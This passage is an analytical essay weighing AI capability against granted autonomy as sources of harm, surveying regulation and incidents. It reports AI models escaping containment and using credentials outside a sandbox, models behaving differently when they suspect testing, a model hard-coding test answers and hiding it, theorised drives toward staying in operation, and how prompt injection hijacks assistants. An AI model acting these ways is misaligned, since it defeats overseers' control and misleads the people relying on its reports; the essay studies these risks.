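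In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reported that the share of projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. The change was larger inside Anthropic, where *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Gwern's argument should hold best for companies like Anthropic that are racing rivals to develop AI.

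### Calls to withhold autonomy

Some researchers want people to refuse the last step to full autonomy, whatever the commercial pressure. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, rank systems by how much of a program's course the model controls. At the lowest level, the program only prints the model's output. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between paths, selects tools, and decides whether to take another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code beyond constraints set in advance. They would forbid this level because such a system could override human control.

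Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research and product marketing and considered how increasing autonomy affects values such as accuracy and safety. Some risks are present at every level of autonomy because they come from the underlying model. Language models make false statements that look correct, and they give different answers to similar questions. Autonomy amplifies these faults because an early mistake feeds into later steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without one. Other effects are both helpful and harmful. For example, an agent that needs less guidance is more useful to its user but also more likely to replace an employee.

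The same arithmetic shows that capability also matters, which their thesis leaves out. At 99.9% reliability per step, the chance of a flawless run rises to 90%, so a better model with more autonomy may be safer than a worse one with less, at least with respect to honest mistakes. Their main claim, that risk grows with the control people cede, is most convincing when the systems compared have similar models. They base it on an analysis of values and cases, without measuring harm. Their top level, like Autonomy Level 5 in "Levels of AGI", also doesn't separate skill from permission.

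Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, thinks the danger lies in combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) asks governments to prevent the building of systems that have all three. A system with only one or two can still be a useful tool, such as a program that predicts protein structures very well and does nothing else. This fits the evidence better than a rule about autonomy alone, because it wouldn't restrict simple autonomous programs such as meeting reminders. However, Aguirre doesn't rely on a test for the combination. He proposes hard caps on computation, with a suggested limit of 10^27 operations for training, alongside strict legal liability for systems with all three properties.

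Neither proposal would stop a long series of small delegations. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on human work and cooperation. If AI takes over that work one task at a time, people could lose their influence even if no system ever disobeys.

### What the rules attach to

Most current rules for advanced models start from capability, or from computation as a stand-in for it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers can contest this, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold using the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII. One criterion covers evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its level of autonomy and the tools it can access. Autonomy is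 therefore one consideration among several, and is treated mostly as a property of the model. The Act deals with permission more directly in its rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, which require developers to design systems that people can oversee.

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes autonomous actions. It covers a model that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in certain ways, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. Under the law, companies design and disclose their own precautions, which GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes as a way to gather evidence for later rules.

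Under California's first AI safety law, a loss of control over a model counts as a reportable critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that after OpenAI's agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, the state said the event fell below the reporting threshold.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, points at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. In the September 2025 version, they cover abilities such as helping with cyberattacks and automating AI research. One level serves to protect limits on autonomy, and it is close to the weak spot in the toy model, where a strong system obtains access that people have withheld. A model reaches this level when it understands its own situation and can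 evade basic oversight well enough that, without further protections, the company can't rule out that it will undermine human control.

Training computation has become a poor guide to capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports Anthropic's clarification that this count includes reinforcement learning, though a commenter expects the largest models to have used more. A model below that threshold isn't a frontier model under SB 53, even if it outperforms older models above it. Aguirre's suggested cap is ten times higher. A limit on pretraining loss would have a different gap, because companies could respond by doing more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan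 warns may be the more dangerous way to make progress.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that three proposals before the US Congress would rely on direct evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Evaluations would catch an efficient model that a computation threshold misses, but they would mainly test the model, not the job someone gives it. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose that regulators judge both by rating a system separately on capability, autonomy, area of use and safety, then applying the strictest result. A modest model with authority to act on its own for long periods could therefore face the same controls as a much stronger one that only answers questions.

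California may later limit one form of autonomy directly. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without human input. A company could comply by keeping its researchers in charge of the design, even if its model could do the work alone. To enforce the cap, the state would need to know how much of the work people still direct, and Anthropic's figure of 26% relies on ratings from its own models.

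## What incidents and tests show about the source of harm

If researchers knew whether capability or autonomy has caused more harm so far, it would be easier to choose which to regulate. The record is short, and a different factor mattered most in each of four recent cases. In a biology trial, AI systems could only give advice. In a theft from a cryptocurrency exchange, the company's own AI tool had enough access to help the thieves. At OpenAI, models obtained access that nobody had granted. In an Anthropic test, two models behaved very differently under similar restrictions.

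### Advice without action

A chatbot that could coach an untrained person through dangerous laboratory work would be harmful without any autonomy. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest randomised trial of this risk in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, researchers randomly gave 153 novices either large language models and the internet or the internet alone, and had them attempt a series of biology tasks. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was whether participants finished a core sequence of the tasks. In the group with AI, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of the group without. The AI group did succeed at one task sooner and in fewer attempts.

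About nine people finished the sequence in total, so the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The trial is better evidence about what held the novices back. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, which suggests they lacked manual skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

AI helped much more with biology tasks done on a computer, where manual skill doesn't matter. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to LLMs raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, often to near or above the level of human experts. The one exception was a test of long written answers, on which novices without AI did about as well.

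The laboratory result is mildly reassuring about tool AI, but it doesn't show that withholding autonomy made the AI safe. The novices' lack of skill protected the public, and a trained biologist would have that skill. The models tested were also from mid-2025, and Anthropic has since judged that Claude Mythos 5, a 2026 model, could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards in place.

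Computer crime doesn't require laboratory skills. Two cryptocurrency thefts in April 2026 took almost $600 million, and the Miami Herald reported that the attackers appeared to have used AI to choose targets and design their attacks. An investigator at the forensics firm TRM Labs inferred the use of AI from a leap in the attackers' sophistication, so the evidence is only suggestive.

Developers mostly limit misuse by restricting which abilities each user can access. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to a model and can try to steer it toward harm. The company therefore sells one underlying model in two forms. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, explains that the widely available form, Fable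 5.2, blocks high-risk cybersecurity requests and most biology research, and a less capable Claude model answers instead. Organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards. Requiring a person to approve every action would add little here, because the user is the one who intends the harm.

### Access granted too freely

An outsider can also misuse someone else's AI system. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the system reads and then follows. Suppose an assistant handles a firm's email, and a stranger sends a message with a line telling it to forward recent invoices to an outside address. The model receives its owner's request and the stranger's message as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which parts are commands.

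Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, warned in 2025 of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An assistant with all three can leak private data to anyone who can get it to read their text. Removing any one of them prevents the leak. If an email assistant can't send anything without approval, a stranger's message may still fool it, but the stranger won't receive the user's invoices. This test is useful because it doesn't require measuring how capable the model is. It only covers stolen data, though, and an agent that can delete files or move money could do serious damage without all three.

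Better models resist prompt-injection attacks more often. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. But an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The largest theft so far to involve a company's own AI was at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange that lost about $6.3 billion in late October 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* describes an operation that began in June. The hackers used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to get into two engineers' computers, and eventually drained the funds from a third engineer's. On 20 October they also used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more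 engineers' machines. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told the newspaper that the attack was new because the AI belonged to the victim rather than the attacker. The other steps, such as reusing stolen credentials and exploiting an overly broad permission to deploy software, did not require a model.

The crypto thefts may have involved AI. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI blames North Korea, and that security experts believe the country's hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people.

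Segal doesn't describe the hijacking as prompt injection, and attackers who already control an employee's computer may be able to instruct an internal tool directly. Either way, the tool was useful to them because it was inside the company, and nothing in Segal's account suggests that it was unusually capable. In terms of the toy model, the thieves made the harmful attempt using access that Binance supplied. The company has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials connected with the affected engineers, according to Cabral (2026) in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*. It is still unclear how much difference the AI made, since hackers who had spent four months on the operation might have reached those two machines some other way.

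### Access taken without permission

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test reached outside systems without the company's permission. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed hacks by their models around that time. But ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) notes that in every other recently reported incident, someone had given the model internet access, deliberately or by mistake. So most of these incidents were failures in granting access, and only OpenAI's involved a model getting past a limit.

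OpenAI responded by restricting access and slowing development. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was tightening network access and permissions across its research systems and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. The pause was a response both to what models had done and to what a new one might be able to do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives as reasons for concern the July incident and early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own risk framework.

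The new restrictions failed within weeks, when a research model gained limited internet access in September. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after July were insufficient. OpenAI then removed live internet access from frontier training altogether, as Campbell (2026) reported in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

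OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, adds that the company's strongest models now continually test the containment, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is quick for a company, but software can do a lot of harm in that time. At the rate Knight Capital lost money in 2012, it would have lost nearly $6 million in 35 seconds.

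These two incidents are the closest real events to the toy model's case of a system that obtains access people have withheld. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because OpenAI may have run thousands of tests in which nothing went wrong. We also can't tell how much capability mattered. If a weaker model would have found the same gaps, the main fault was poor security. OpenAI says the risks of internal testing grow as models become more capable.

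The policy proposals in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) take both capability and autonomy into account. Lehane asks Congress for mandatory, capability-based safety rules that would apply only to the few laboratories building the most capable systems. He argues separately that developers should have to monitor for misaligned behaviour as models gain autonomy, use more powerful tools and run for longer.

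### Two models in the same kind of test

Anthropic has tested whether its models stay within their limits by putting them in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a restricted computing environment. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for the later Mythos 5.2.

The later model is also more capable. Pogorelec reports that it found 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in an Anthropic benchmark, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. A Mozilla engineer said it roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1, the previous version. If the sandbox result holds elsewhere, a model can become both more capable and less inclined to exceed its limits.

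Mythos 5.2's behaviour in tests may not be a fair guide to its behaviour in real use, because it said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

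Suspicion could explain the whole improvement. Suppose a model leaves its sandbox in 39% of the scenarios where it suspects nothing and in none where it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 92% of scenarios, it will leave in only 3.1% of them overall (0.08 × 39%), even though its behaviour outside tests hasn't changed. But Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% on the same test, and it presumably voiced suspicion less often. That suggests at least part of the improvement is real, unless Opus 5.5 was suspicious without writing it down.

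Results also depend on the test. Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's misaligned behaviour as low in its general automated assessment, similar to that of the earlier model Opus 4.8. A company relying on that assessment alone would not have expected a rate of 39% in a weak sandbox.

A lower rate of bad behaviour doesn't guarantee lower risk. *Section 4a* summarises part of Anthropic's safety report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. It quotes the company as calling the model its best-aligned so far, but also probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Misaligned acts had become rarer, but a more capable model can do more damage with each one. For example, if the rate falls to a twelfth of its previous level while the average damage grows twentyfold, the expected harm rises by about two-thirds.

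### Three explanations

Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised tool AI in 2012 as a researcher at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for his and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers can't get a docile tool just by wanting one. Training AI systems to be effective tends to make them more driven, because persistence and initiative help solve hard problems. Training also rewards cheating that goes unnoticed. Without being asked to cheat, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values without solving the problem, and users reported that it hid this from them. On this view, systems become more goal-directed as they become more capable, and restrictions on their autonomy will eventually fail.

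The OpenAI incidents fit this account well, but the Mythos comparison doesn't, since the more capable model stayed within its limits far more often. MIRI could answer that a driven system will behave well until the test is over if it recognises that it is being tested. That is possible, but then both high and low violation rates would count as support. The argument would be easier to assess if it made a prediction that could turn out false, such as that models with low violation rates in tests will exceed their limits more often in ordinary use.

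The 3.7 Sonnet example also shows a model trying too hard to pass its assigned test rather than pursuing a goal of its own. This is only partly reassuring, because a system can bypass a limit just because it blocks the assigned task.

In his September 2026 essay on the incidents, Bengio blames the way developers train these models. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to choose actions by their effects, and larger models trained for longer are better at finding actions that work. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so a system may seek both even if no one specified them as goals. Training meant to align the model rewards whatever human raters approve of, and raters can fall for flattery or fail to notice scheming. He expects the misbehaviour to grow more severe as models become more capable, unless developers change the training method.

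Bengio and MIRI expect much the same from current systems, but they disagree about whether a system can be very capable without being goal-directed. If Bengio is right, a different kind of training could produce capability without goal-directedness, though nobody has yet demonstrated this in a very capable system. This has become harder since 2024, because much of the recent large gain in capability came from reinforcement learning, which he blames for goal-directedness.

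The best reply to Bengio is that the current training method can produce very different behaviour. Anthropic presumably trained both Mythos models by imitation followed by reinforcement learning, yet one left the sandbox over twelve times as often as the other. Developers may therefore be able to fix a good deal without starting again. But Bengio's account of alignment training suggests that rewarding good behaviour under observation may mostly teach a model to behave well under observation. The suspicion expressed in Mythos 5.2's output keeps that possibility open. Neither his diagnosis nor MIRI's explains much about the biology trial or Binance, where people supplied the harmful aim or would have had to. LawZero's safety case for the Scientist AI likewise does not cover misuse.

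In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. A very capable system can have little power if people limit what it can affect. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI systems from gaining too much power than try to halt the growth of capability, and they favour familiar engineering methods such as monitoring, fail-safes and giving each program only the access it needs. They would put most defences against misuse outside the model. A California bill that OpenAI endorsed in September 2026 takes this approach by requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to follow federal screening standards.

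This explanation fits the biology trial and the Binance theft best. Novices in the trial could still do little in a laboratory, even with a capable adviser. The AI tool used in the theft was not known to be especially capable, but it had considerable power inside Binance. The explanation also fits the incidents in which companies had given their models internet access.

The OpenAI incidents are the main difficulty for the view that risk depends more on granted autonomy, because the models gained power that people had tried to withhold, and did so again after the company tightened its controls. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that containment is a security problem and that OpenAI's early attempts were inadequate. They could add that the company later found a stricter option, cutting off live internet access. But that option has a drawback, and Anthropic's usage data suggest that people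 grant more autonomy as they get used to a system.

Their case also depends on defenders finding flaws before the models do, and greater capability helps both. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to fix bugs in Firefox, and its engineer said that each round left fewer and subtler bugs to find. A company that uses its best model to check a sandbox gets a similar benefit, provided the model reports every flaw it finds.
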